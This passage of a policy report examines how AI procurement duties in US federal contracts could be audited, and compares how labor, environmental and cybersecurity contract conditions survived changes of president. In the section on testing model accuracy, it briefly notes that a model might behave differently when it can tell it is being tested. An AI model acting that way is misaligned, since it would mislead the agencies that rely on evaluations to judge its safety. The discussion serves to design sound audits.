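To check whether a supplier met the reporting deadline, an assessor needs a definition of an incident and the times when the supplier discovered and reported it. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile systems, disclosed to investors that it had discovered an intruder in an employee's email three days earlier. If the 72-hour reporting duty in defense contracts also applied, an assessor could check whether IEH met it just by comparing the time of discovery with the timestamp on any report to the Defense Department.

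Incidents that a supplier never reported are harder to find. The assessor would have to search system logs and customer complaints, and talk to employees away from their managers. A supplier can also avoid triggering the reporting deadline by not looking for incidents. Even so, two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually agree on whether the supplier met the deadline. They could not make that judgment under the Energy Department's clause, which requires a supplier to maintain a process for handling reports of bad outputs but sets no deadline for telling the government about them.

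Truth-seeking is much less definite. The Energy Department defines it as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations." An assessor cannot measure a model's orientation but could measure how often its answers are correct. The test would need a set of questions, agreed answers, grading rules and a pass mark, and the supplier would have to keep the model unchanged while it ran. The clause sets no pass mark, but the Energy Department tells its officials to set minimum accuracy levels when they invite bids, so they could add one for each purchase.

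The assessor also needs enough questions. Suppose a model would get 95% of all relevant questions right. On a random sample of *n* questions, its score will fall within this distance of 95% about 19 times in 20:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*)

With 100 questions, the distance is about four percentage points, so the assessor could not reliably tell this model from one whose true score was 92%. With 2,000 questions, it falls to about one point.

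The assessor can also measure how well a model acknowledges uncertainty, which is part of OMB's definition of truth-seeking. One way is to ask the model for a confidence level with each answer and check whether the answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

This approach fails on contested political questions. The Energy Department's clause suggests "prompt-pair" tests, in which the assessor makes the same request twice and changes only the political side. The assessor might ask for criticism of a Republican governor's budget and then of a Democrat's, and compare the answers for length, tone and refusals. But one budget may be worse than the other, in which case a harsher answer would be accurate rather than biased, and honest assessors with different politics could disagree about whether it was. OMB's version of neutrality also depends on whether the developer deliberately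 put a partisan judgment into the model, which an assessor could establish only from training instructions, internal messages and interviews.

| Duty | What an assessor would need | Would two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 72 hours | A definition, the times of discovery and reporting, and logs to look for unreported incidents | Usually |
| Delete government data when the contract ends | A full list of where the data went, and access to storage, backups and models trained on it | Usually, if the list is complete |
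| Give notice when safeguards weaken | A record of each version, and the same safety tests run before and after a change | Often, but they may dispute which changes are material |
| Answer factual questions accurately | Questions, agreed answers, a pass mark and a fixed version of the model | Yes, once the parties settle these |
| Stay ideologically neutral | Paired requests, a rule for judging differences, and training records to show intent | Often not |

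AI is easier to check than a supplier's network in one respect. An assessor has to examine a company's computers and interview its staff to judge the 110 requirements, but an agency can put 2,000 questions to a model overnight and repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version. Davies criticized CMMC for relying too heavily on assessments made at one point in time, which would be a bigger problem for AI because developers replace their models far more often than suppliers rebuild their networks. The agency would have to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them, and allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

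The American successor to the Orange Book scheme has moved toward narrow tests of this kind. In 2014 it announced that broad evaluations of operating systems no longer improved security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific functions. The risk is that officials will choose duties because they are easy to check. A developer could report every incident within 72 hours and score 97% on factual questions, and still sell a model that helps people break into computer networks.

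A vague duty is easier to enforce if the supplier must report its own test results. If a developer tells the Energy Department that its model passed a bias test it had failed, investigators have a specific false statement, as they did with MORSECORP's score.

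## Labor conditions in federal contracts, by statute and by presidential order

Congress and presidents have both used federal contracts to set pay and hiring rules, often for the same companies. The record shows what difference it makes whether Congress or a president sets a condition. It also shows whether companies keep a practice after the condition requiring it ends.

### Three statutes

The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires companies on federal construction contracts above $2,000 to pay workers in each trade at least the local prevailing wage, which the Labor Department determines. Congress passed it after builders won federal jobs by bringing in cheaper workers from other regions. The Service Contract Act of 1965 gives similar protection to workers on federal service contracts, such as cleaners and guards. If a company breaks either law, the government can withhold payments to it and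 bar it from federal contracts for three years.

The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936 covers federal contractors that make or supply goods. Congress passed it a year after the Supreme Court struck down a much broader law on industrial wages and hours. The act set minimum wages, required overtime pay after eight hours a day or 40 a week, and banned child labor. Two years later, the Fair Labor Standards Act applied similar rules to most of private industry. This is probably the best historical example of a contract condition serving as a model for a general law. The 1938 act also made Walsh-Healey largely redundant. The Labor Department stopped setting separate minimum wages for each industry in the 1960s, after losing in court, and Congress dropped the eight-hour rule in 1985.

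A president can suspend the Davis-Bacon Act in a national emergency but cannot repeal it. Four presidents suspended it between 1934 and 2005, each for less than six months.

### Four presidential orders

Presidents have often used federal contracts to impose requirements that Congress would not impose on all employers. In 2014, for example, President Obama raised the minimum wage for workers on federal contracts when Congress would not raise it nationally. The coverage figures below are the government's own estimates.

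| Order | Main requirement | Reach | How it ended | Contracts already signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 11246 (1965) | No discrimination; larger contractors also had to plan how to employ more minorities and women where they had too few | A fifth to a quarter of US workers | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The clause stayed in them, but the Labor Department stopped enforcing it |
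| Contractor minimum wage (2014) | $10.10 an hour from 2015, adjusted yearly | Raises for about 200,000 workers | The 2021 order replaced it for newer contracts | It still applies to some older ones |
| Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces (2014) | Bidders for contracts above $500,000 had to disclose three years of labor-law violations | Companies with about 28 million workers | Congress canceled its rules in March 2017, and Trump revoked it | A judge had blocked the disclosure rule the day before it was due to start |
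| Contractor minimum wage (2021) | $15 an hour from January 30, 2022, adjusted yearly | Raises for about 330,000 workers | Trump revoked it in March 2025 | The Labor Department stopped enforcing the wage |

Executive Order 11246 imposed the most demanding requirements on employers. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to compare its workforce in each occupation with the qualified workers available locally. If it employed too few minorities or women, it had to set goals and a timetable and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. The duty covered all the company's sites, including those that did no government work.

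Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025. Three days later, the acting labor secretary halted all enforcement, including pending cases, according to *President Trump Rescinds 60-Year-Old Executive Order 11246 on Equal Employment Opportunity* (Morrison, Prince and colleagues, 2025). Contractors could follow the old rules for 90 more days. But the clause that the old order required was part of nearly every government contract, so a company's contract could still require an affirmative action plan that the new order suggested might be illegal.

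The same office at the Labor Department enforced similar duties toward veterans and people with disabilities. Those duties came from statutes, so Trump's order left them in place. The department paused their enforcement anyway and did not resume it until July.

Agencies can remove an order's rules faster than they add them. In 2009, an order by Obama required companies taking over a service contract to offer jobs to the previous contractor's qualified workers first. Trump revoked the order in October 2019. By May 2020, the Labor Department and the FAR Council had both deleted their rules without asking for public comment, because the rules no longer had a legal basis. Biden issued a new version of the order in 2021, which Trump also revoked.

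Congress ended Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces more thoroughly by using the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities cancel a recent regulation and bars agencies from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation. A later president could reissue the order but would have great difficulty adding its requirements to the FAR.

### What remains of the contractor minimum wage

The contractor minimum wage set by the 2021 order had reached $17.75 an hour when Trump revoked the order on March 14, 2025. The day before, the Labor Department had filed a brief defending the order as a valid use of presidential authority (PubKGroup, *President Trump Ends $15-Per-Hour Contractor Minimum Wage Rate After Filing a Brief*). Trump also revoked Biden orders that favored companies that had apprenticeships or stayed neutral toward unions (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Axes $15 Contractor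 Wage, Infrastructure Project Orders*, 2025).

It was unclear whether Obama's 2014 order would apply again, because Biden's order had "superseded" it from January 30, 2022, but neither Biden nor Trump had revoked it. Littler's *DOL Notice Indicates Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Does Not Apply* described an argument that the 2014 order therefore covered new contracts. The Labor Department took a narrower view in February 2026. Its *Minimum Wage for Federal Contracts Covered by Executive Order 13658* applies the 2014 order only to contracts signed between January 1, 2015, and January 29, 2022, and not renewed or extended since. Workers on those contracts have been entitled to $13.65 an hour since May 11, 2026, or $9.55 if they receive tips, according to HR Law Watch's *DOL Sets New Minimum Wage Rates for Certain Federal Contracts* (2026).

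The 2014 order still applies, but to few contracts. Agencies usually buy services for a year at a time with options to extend, and the order no longer covers any contract extended this way since January 2022. It probably still covers mainly long agreements, such as those for running hotels in national parks.

A worker on a 2021 contract that has not been renewed or extended still has a minimum wage of $13.65, while a worker on a 2023 contract lost a minimum of $17.75 and is not covered by the older order. But most of these workers are also covered by Davis-Bacon or the Service Contract Act, so the revocation mainly hurts people in places and jobs where the prevailing wage is low.

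### Whether the affirmative action order changed hiring

Economists have studied Executive Order 11246 far more than the other presidential orders. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, Leonard (1984) compared employment at more than 68,000 workplaces in 1974 and 1980. Black men's share of jobs rose from 5.8% to 6.7% at federal contractors, and from 5.3% to 5.9% at other companies. The increase was still larger at contractors after he adjusted for differences such as size, industry and region.

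Inspections made a large difference. Leonard (1990) estimated in *The Impact of Affirmative Action Regulation and Equal Employment Law*, a later review of the evidence, that the program raised the growth of Black men's employment by 0.62 percentage points a year at contractors that officials had not inspected and by 1.91 at those they had. Yet officials did not concentrate on the workplaces with the fewest Black employees. Among defense contractors in the late 1970s, they inspected 11% of workplaces with no Black men and 30% of those where Black men held 10% to 20% of jobs. Part of that gap may reflect size, because officials preferred to inspect large workplaces, and small ones are more likely to have no Black employees.

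Companies routinely missed their own hiring goals, but those with higher goals hired more of the workers the goals covered. A company's goal also predicted its later workforce better than its past record did. This is mildly encouraging for AI laws such as California's, which let developers write their own safety frameworks. The comparison is limited, though, because officials had negotiated many of the hiring goals during reviews.

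The gains did not last once enforcement weakened. After President Reagan took office in 1981, the enforcement office doubled its reviews but did fewer in-depth audits and phased out back-pay awards. Between 1980 and 1984, Black employment grew more slowly at contractors than elsewhere. Leonard wrote that contractors seemed to be returning to the path they had been on before the government intervened. Laws that people can enforce in court may be harder for a president to weaken. Kalev and Dobbin (2017), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, cite evidence that Reagan's policies affected administrative enforcement immediately but the courts more slowly.

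Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Using data from 1978 to 2004, he compared 36,030 workplaces that gained a federal contract and later lost it with about 162,000 that never had one. The Black share of employees was flat before the first contract, which suggests that the government was not simply choosing companies that were already hiring more Black workers.

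After a workplace became a contractor, the Black share of its workforce grew by about 0.18 percentage points a year. The share started at an average of 13.5% and was almost 0.9 points higher five years later. After the workplace lost its contractor status, the share kept growing, by about 0.17 points a year, or roughly another 0.8 points in five years. That was about half as fast as in the last years under contract, but as fast as when the duty first applied.

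Miller checked whether companies kept increasing their Black share of employees after a contract ended because they hoped to win another. Officials awarded contracts without regard to a company's racial makeup, and companies had not increased their Black share before winning their first one. After four years without a contract, a company had only about an 8% chance of getting one the next year. Companies that won another contract had behaved no differently in the meantime from those that never did.

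Miller's preferred explanation is that the order led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests and trained personnel staff. In his model, an employer estimates an applicant's ability by combining what it has learned about that person with the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = *w* × individual score + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *s* / (*s* + 1)

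Here *s* measures how reliable the employer's information about the individual is, compared with how closely applicants cluster around the average. Suppose two applicants both score 80, the average for both groups is 50, and the employer hires anyone it rates above 60. It learned about the white applicant through a trusted employee's referral, so *s* is 1 and the estimate is 65. It knows less about the Black applicant, so *s* is one third, the estimate is 57.5, and the employer hires only the white applicant.

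Now the employer adds a job test that increases *s* by 1 for everyone, and both applicants score 80 again. The estimates rise to 70 and about 67, and both get jobs. The employer has already paid to develop the test and has good reason to keep using it after the contract ends.

The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive. Other researchers found that contractors used more formal screening methods than similar companies, but Miller could not rule out other explanations, such as new Black employees referring their friends or managers changing their minds about Black workers.

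Miller thinks earlier studies understated the order's effect because they compared current contractors with a group that included former ones, whose hiring the order had already changed. That may explain part of his disagreement with Leonard about the 1980s. But his sample also left out companies that were already contractors when they first appeared in the data, and about half of his workplaces were in retail. These were mostly occasional suppliers rather than companies that mainly did government work.

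*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus 2015) also found that gains persisted after contracts ended, using data on more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003. Black and Native American workers benefited most. The order did not raise the employment of Hispanic or Asian workers, and white women's share fell. Progress slowed substantially after the early 1980s.

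By this century the effect seems to have disappeared. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu, 2023) combined contract records with census data from 19 states for 2001 to 2014. Becoming a contractor had little or no effect on a company's share of Black workers. Crossing the $50,000 threshold, above which a company had to write an affirmative action plan, made no difference either. Even companies below their targets did not improve, which suggests that the lack of effect was not due to companies having already met them.

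Officials evaluated only about 1% of contractors a year, and audits did not raise the share of Black workers. The 2025 revision of *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* describes a "disconnect" between following the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce. A company could write an adequate plan every year without changing how it hired.

### Clauses against diversity programs

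In the order that ended affirmative action for contractors, Trump also told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violated federal anti-discrimination law. Contractors also had to agree that obeying that law was material to payment. Morrison and colleagues explain that these terms make a False Claims Act case easier to bring, because the certification could be false and the contractor has already agreed that compliance is material.

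On March 26, 2026, Trump signed another order that dictated the wording of a contract clause, now FAR 52.222-90. The contractor promises not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities." *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026) defines these as "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity" in areas including hiring, promotion, the choice of vendors, and access to training or mentoring. The contractor must open its records on request and report any subcontractor violations that it knows or could reasonably know about. A contractor that violates the clause can lose the contract and its eligibility for future ones.

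Federal law already barred most employers from treating workers differently because of their race. The clause adds penalties that contractors have more reason to fear, including triple damages and debarment. Trump's stated reason is that DEI activities shrink the pool of workers and increase turnover, and that contractors pass the cost on to the government. The order gives no figures to support this.

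Supporters can reasonably say they are correcting a fault in the old order. Lawrence Silberman, who was undersecretary of labor in the early 1970s, later wrote that numerical goals had led to "the very quotas" that officials wanted to avoid. Leonard found that companies missed their goals far too often for the goals to have worked as rigid quotas, but he accepted that the reversal in the 1980s might mean white workers had faced discrimination in the 1970s.

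The FAR Council issued the new clause as a class deviation on April 17, only three weeks after Trump signed the order, according to Crowell's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398 With FAR 52.222-90*. By then, associations of universities and contractors had sued to block the order. Faegre Drinker's *FAR Council Issues Model Deviation FAR Clause and Guidance* gives April 24 as the date for adding the clause to new solicitations and July 24 as the deadline for existing contracts.

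Contractors could refuse to change an existing contract, but they risked losing it. Koses (2026), in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, told GSA's contracting officers to "make every effort" to get contractors to agree. If a contractor refused, the officer was to consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs and, if not, terminate it for convenience.

The clause also applies more widely than GSA's AI clause. Contractors must pass it down to subcontractors at every tier, including those that sell commercial products, unless the work takes place abroad. An AI developer working as a subcontractor must therefore accept the clause even if the developer never handles government data. The clause is also in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the agreement for running a national physics laboratory. The Energy Department's instructions on the Unbiased AI Principles do not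 yet cover such laboratories.

### Whether AI developers would keep their safeguards

If Miller's explanation is right, an AI developer might keep some practices after a federal contract ends. A secure system for storing model weights and a team that tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive to set up but remain useful to the company. By contrast, an extra filter costs money on every request, so the developer would save by removing it. Even the useful practices might not last as long as hiring methods do, because a developer may have to redesign a safety test for next year's model, while a good job test will probably still work on next year's applicants.

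A requirement also has to change a company's practices before that change can last. A developer that complies with M-26-04 by sending an agency a model card it had already published would have no new practice to continue, just as the contractors that wrote plans but hired as before had none.

How the condition ends also matters. Miller's companies lost their contracts while the order stayed in force, and nobody penalized them for continuing affirmative action. If a new president stopped enforcing an AI safety clause for everyone, developers would be more like Leonard's contractors in the 1980s, whose earlier gains began to reverse. A president could also replace the clause with one that punished the old practice, as Trump did with some programs that contractors had built under affirmative action. GSA's March draft would have done something similar to AI safety filters by banning refusals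 based on a supplier's own policies.

Anthropic could provide an early test, because researchers could check whether it keeps the security measures it adopted for military work now that the Defense Department has canceled its contracts with the company, which it did in March 2026. But Anthropic is still fighting its exclusion in court and may expect to return to military work. If so, it could keep the measures for that reason rather than out of habit. Miller had to rule out the same explanation for the companies he studied.

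## What made procurement conditions survive a change of government

Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to take affirmative action, survived ten changes of president and ended the day after the eleventh. Few conditions not backed by statute have lasted nearly as long. The table compares it with fifteen other conditions from labor, environmental, cybersecurity and AI policy. A condition counts as surviving a change of president if it was still in force six months after the new president took office. For conditions still in force, years are counted to early December 2026.

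| Condition | Legal form | Start | End or current status | Changes of president survived | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Bacon Act (construction wages) | Statute | March 3, 1931 | In force (95.8 years) | 16 | – |
| Duty to buy energy-efficient products, including Energy Star | Statute | August 8, 2005 | In force (21.3 years) | 4 | – |
| Section 889 (Chinese telecommunications equipment) | Statute | August 13, 2018 | In force (8.3 years) | 2 | – |
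| Executive Order 11246 (affirmative action) | Executive order | September 24, 1965 | January 21, 2025 (59.3 years) | 10 | Trump revoked it |
| Green electronics order (EPEAT) | Executive order | January 24, 2007 | March 19, 2015 (8.1 years) | 1 | Obama replaced it |
| Contractor minimum wage, 2014 | Executive order | February 12, 2014 | January 30, 2022, for new contracts (8.0 years) | 2 | Biden replaced it with a higher wage |
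| Contractor minimum wage, 2021 | Executive order | April 27, 2021 | March 14, 2025 (3.9 years) | 0 | Trump revoked it |
| Federal sustainability order | Executive order | December 8, 2021 | January 20, 2025 (3.1 years) | 0 | Trump revoked it |
| FedRAMP (cloud security) | OMB memorandum, then statute | December 8, 2011 | In force; a statute since December 23, 2022 (11.0 years as a memorandum) | 3 | – |
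| Software security attestation | OMB memorandum | September 14, 2022 | January 23, 2026 (3.4 years) | 1 | OMB rescinded it |
| Biden memorandum on buying AI | OMB memorandum | September 24, 2024 | April 3, 2025 (0.5 years) | 0 | OMB replaced it |
| Unbiased AI Principles memorandum | OMB memorandum | December 11, 2025 | In force until December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise (1.0 years) | None yet | – |
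| 95% green purchasing rule | FAR rule | May 31, 2011 | May 22, 2024 (13.0 years) | 2 | The FAR Council replaced it |
| Sustainable purchasing rule | FAR rule | May 22, 2024 | February 15, 2025 (0.7 years) | 0 | GSA cleared agencies to drop its non-statutory half |
| CMMC (defense suppliers' cybersecurity) | Defense Department rule | November 30, 2020 | Continues without outside assessment since July 13, 2026 (6.0 years) | 2 | – |
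| GSA's AI clause | Class deviation | October 19, 2026 | In force (0.1 years) | None yet | – |

All three statutes are still in force, and their median age is 21 years. The median executive order lasted 8.0 years. The median OMB memorandum lasted 3.4 years, excluding the one still in force and counting FedRAMP only until it became a statute. The median for regulations is 6.0 years and may rise, because the middle case, CMMC, still exists.

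These medians could easily change, because the sample is small and hand-picked. Adding one more order, Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces, which lasted 2.7 years, would lower the median for executive orders from 8.0 years to 5.9. The sample may also miss obscure rules that lasted ten years, because famous old rules and recently ended ones are easier to think of. The timing of the endings is more informative, since five of the nine conditions that have ended did so within eleven weeks of Trump's return to office.

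### Software attestation

In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and several federal agencies installed the update. Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on cybersecurity, under which NIST published a framework of practices for writing secure software, such as controlling who can change the code and checking it for known flaws. OMB then told agencies, in memoranda from 2022 and 2023, to have each software vendor attest that it had followed NIST's guidance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026).

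According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the federal cybersecurity agency drew up a common form for this, which the White House approved in March 2024. That was 34 months after Biden's order, and the requirement lasted another 22 months.

In his last week in office, Biden ordered officials to write attestation into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Trump dropped that plan in June 2025, which many in the industry took as a sign that he disliked attestation altogether, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A separate FAR case on software security, opened in 2023, was still at the proposed-rule stage in September 2025. When Vought rescinded both memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), no regulation or statute kept the requirement in place.

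Vought argued that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." He left agencies free to keep using the attestation form, consult NIST's framework, and ask vendors for a list of the components in their software, but vendors can no longer expect every agency to ask for attestation.

Suppliers had little reason to defend the attestation requirement, and those with mature security programs lost nothing when OMB dropped the form. Steve Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, now runs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group "didn’t find the attestation especially burdensome," because any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet NIST's framework anyway. His main complaint was that the form covered too few of the framework's practices.

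### How FedRAMP became a statute

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, also began as a memorandum. Before then, a company selling a cloud service to ten agencies could face ten separate security reviews. In December 2011 the federal chief information officer, who works within OMB, created a common review process whose results other agencies could reuse. The program operated under that memorandum for eleven years (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Codified*, 2023), and Trump left it in place throughout his first term.

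In September 2022 the House took up a bill to write the program into law, using a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, 2022). Leaders normally save this procedure for bills that both parties support. Congress then put the text into the annual defense authorization act, which Biden signed on December 23. The act set up a board to oversee the program and pushed agencies to rely on one another's approvals.

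FedRAMP continued to change under the statute. In July 2024, OMB replaced the program's 2011 memorandum with a new one, "effectively creating a new program with the same name," according to FedRAMP's website. Trump's OMB kept that Biden memorandum and in August 2025 approved guidance the memorandum called for. By contrast, OMB had replaced Biden's AI memoranda within eleven weeks of Trump's inauguration.

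FedRAMP's legal protection is also temporary. The provisions expire five years after Biden signed them, on December 23, 2027, unless Congress extends them.

### The repeal of the green purchasing rules

Biden's sustainability order of December 8, 2021, told agencies to buy sustainable products wherever practicable. In August 2023, the FAR Council proposed a rule to carry out the order, and the rule took effect on May 22, 2024, more than 29 months after the order. The rule restated four programs that Congress had already required, covering recycled materials, energy and water efficiency, products made from plants and other biological materials, and substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It also added three Environmental Protection Agency programs that Congress had not required, which were the WaterSense label, the Safer Choice label, and the agency's list of recommended standards,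 which included EPEAT.

Since 2011, the FAR had required 95% of new contract actions to be for products that were green in some way. That rule carried out orders from 2007 and 2009. Obama replaced those orders in 2015 and Trump revoked the replacement in 2018, but the rule stayed in the FAR because nobody rewrote it. It was still officially "interim" after thirteen years. When two critics warned that the 2024 rule would damage suppliers and military readiness, the Council replied in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2024) that the duty was not new.

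The 2024 rule did not fare as well. Trump revoked the sustainability order on his first day back in office, in *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025). *CAAC Letter 2025-02* (Clark, 2025) allowed civilian agencies to cut back the rule by class deviation 26 days later. Clark, who directed acquisition policy at GSA, attached a marked-up copy of the FAR text that deleted the three programs Congress had not required and kept the four it had.

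In November 2025, GSA went further and removed clauses on waste reduction and the disclosure of greenhouse gas emissions. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 23* (Koses, 2025) listed the statutes behind the remaining duties. Agencies must still buy sustainable products "to the maximum extent practicable," but the definition of a sustainable product is now much narrower.

The 2024 rule has not been formally repealed. Neither round of proposed FAR rules published by late September 2026 covered the environmental part. Until the Council finishes a new version, a president who liked the old text could restore much of it by telling agencies to rescind their deviations.

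Energy Star kept its place in federal purchasing because a 2005 law requires agencies to buy products with its label or other efficient products that the Energy Department designates. The Trump administration still tried to close the program, proposing in its May 2025 budget request to abolish the office that ran it. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, local governments and advocacy groups had already signed a letter asking the administration to keep the program (SEJ, *Energy Star Has Emerged Stronger After Trump's EPA Tried To End It*).

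Congress sided with them by requiring the administration to spend at least $33 million on Energy Star in fiscal year 2026, the first mandatory amount it had set, according to CommercialSearch's *Energy Star to Gain $33M Lifeline From Congress for 2026*. Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026, the same day Vought ended software attestation.

Energy Star is weaker than it was. In March the Environmental Protection Agency handed leadership of the program to the Energy Department, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* notes that the agreement did not settle whether the funding would move too. Brady (2026), reporting for NPR, could not get the agency to say how many of the program's staff remained. A coalition letter published by ASHRAE (2026), an engineering society, described the funding as roughly level with recent years but well below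 that of a decade ago. According to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*, lawmakers were then considering how to fund and run the program in fiscal year 2027.

### Why some conditions lasted

The best predictor of a condition's survival is a statute that requires agencies to impose it. Clark's letter is close to a natural experiment, because on the same day the same officials kept the part of a rule covering purchases Congress had required and dropped the rest. Energy Star and EPEAT both rate computers, and federal buyers had used both for years, but only Energy Star purchases were required by law. A law that only recognizes a program is not enough. Congress wrote WaterSense into law in 2018 without requiring agencies to buy products with its label, and Clark removed it along with the others.

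A statute can also require a new administration to continue work its predecessor left unfinished. The defense act that codified FedRAMP also bars agencies from buying certain Chinese semiconductors from December 23, 2027. In 2026, under Trump, the FAR Council was taking comments on a rule to carry out the ban.

Executive Order 11246 lasted for decades without a statute of its own, probably because it had support in both parties. President Johnson, a Democrat, signed it, and President Nixon, a Republican, used it to set hiring goals for builders. In 1985 President Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, wanted to weaken the order, but the labor secretary and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed him, and Reagan left it alone. By 2025, most Republican leaders had turned against affirmative action, and the president revoked the order, which he could do without Congress.

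Explaining a rule's survival by bipartisan support is circular if the only evidence of that support is that the rule survived. Votes are better evidence. FedRAMP's supporters were confident enough to use a House procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and Energy Star's funding passed both chambers of a Republican Congress by wide margins. Rules can also survive through indifference. A 2009 order encouraging contractors to ban texting while driving was still in effect in 2024, after Trump's first term and most of Biden's, presumably because no president saw a reason to revoke it.

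Suppliers' spending on compliance seems to protect a rule when it has given them something they would lose if the rule ended. The amount they have spent matters less. The manufacturers who defended Executive Order 11246 in 1985 had built personnel departments around it, and the order gave them some cover if white employees sued over their hiring goals. Contractors had spent far more by 2025, but that did not save the order. A FedRAMP approval gives a cloud company an advantage over rivals without one, and an Energy Star label lets an appliance maker charge more for a product, but a signed attestation form gives a supplier no such benefit.

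The same logic can work against a rule, as it did with CMMC. When the department suspended outside assessment, few of the companies that would need a certificate had one, so companies that wanted relief far outnumbered those with an investment to protect.

Having an outside body maintain a standard seems to make little difference to whether the government keeps requiring it. A nonprofit runs EPEAT, and NIST, which is not the buyer, maintains the software framework. Both standards still exist, but the federal requirements to use them are gone. An outside body does make a requirement easier to restore. A future OMB director could bring back software attestation with a short memorandum, because the framework and the form are ready to use.

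The survival of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the hardest to explain, because no statute required certification by outside assessors, although Congress had asked the Defense Department for a cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. Trump's first administration created the program with five levels of security, Biden's cut them to three, and Trump's second began putting it into contracts in November 2025. Both parties worry about China stealing weapons designs, which probably explains why neither later administration abolished it.

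But CMMC survived partly because it required so little of suppliers for so long. For most of them, outside assessment was always a year or more away, and the department suspended it four months before it was due, without a change of president. A rule that has not yet burdened anyone much is easy to keep, so CMMC's six years are weaker evidence of durability than they appear in the table.

### The AI memoranda and GSA's clause

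The Unbiased AI Principles have almost none of the features that helped other conditions last. No statute requires them, and they come from one party's campaign against "woke" AI. Suppliers objected to them and have invested little in complying, since most can hand over documents they already have. No outside body maintains a standard of neutrality. OMB also has to decide whether to renew the memorandum in December 2027, thirteen months before the next president takes office. If that president is a Democrat, the principles will probably be withdrawn within weeks.

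The rules on government data have better prospects. Biden's OMB told agencies to keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and Trump's OMB kept both aims when it replaced the memorandum. These aims are partly backed by a law, the Advancing American AI Act, another section of the 2022 defense act. It directs OMB to make sure that AI contracts address privacy, civil liberties and the ownership and security of government data. The table lists Biden's memorandum as a failure that lasted six months, but some of its content has already survived one change of president in the memorandum that replaced it.

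GSA's clause contains both kinds of term. A later administration could rescind the whole class deviation with one memorandum, but it would have little reason to drop the ban on training public models on government data. It would be more likely to cut the few remaining terms on ideology. The fate of the duty to report weakened safeguards is harder to predict, since neither party has made an issue of it and no statute requires it. It might last because nobody cares enough to remove it, as happened with the texting order.

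GSA plans to put the clause through formal rulemaking, which would once have protected it considerably. The interim green purchasing rule stayed in the FAR for years after the orders behind it were gone, because removing it would have taken another rulemaking. Now that agencies can set a rule aside by class deviation within weeks, a finished rule protects a condition much less than it did in 2018.

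The FAR Council's proposed reviews could also end some clauses early. OMB says they will happen at least every four years, the lifespan Trump suggested for non-statutory provisions in *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (Federal Register, 2025), although Wiley Rein's account of the proposed rules gives five years. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the reviews would cover only provisions that neither a statute nor an executive order requires, so a FAR clause that implemented an AI executive order would be exempt while the order remained in force.

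### When easy reversal is a merit

A rule that is hard to remove is valuable only if it is still a good rule, and with AI that is difficult to know even a few years ahead. The Davis-Bacon Act's $2,000 threshold is outdated because Congress has not raised it since setting it in 1935. A computing-power threshold or a list of required safety tests for AI could become just as outdated within a few years.

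Suppliers' wish for predictability can also leave a regulation out of date. Some companies told the FAR Council that they could not keep up with a changing list of recommended green standards. The Council therefore tied the 2024 rule to the list as it stood in October 2023 and promised to take public comments before adopting a newer one. A list of AI model tests fixed that same month would have predated the sale of agents that can work for hours without supervision.

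Easy reversal also limits the damage from a bad condition. Suppliers got the ban on refusals in GSA's March draft removed in three months by sending comments to GSA, which would not have worked if Congress had enacted the ban. A procedure that makes strict safety conditions permanent would do the same for "any lawful use" terms, though people who want strict conditions tend to imagine their own side writing them.

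A drawback of short-lived rules is that suppliers are less willing to make expensive changes to comply with them. A developer can write a model card for a rule that might last two years, but it would have good reason to wait for the next election before rebuilding its data centers to protect model weights from foreign spies. Short-lived rules are therefore better suited to setting the details of a test than to imposing duties that need years of investment.

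Under Energy Star, a 2005 law requires agencies to buy efficient products, while officials decide what counts as efficient and raise the standard as technology improves. Congress could similarly require agencies to buy only AI models that had passed the government's current safety tests, and let a technical agency revise the tests every few months. But a president who disliked the tests could have the agency weaken them without changing the law.

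## Who has the right to make policy by contract

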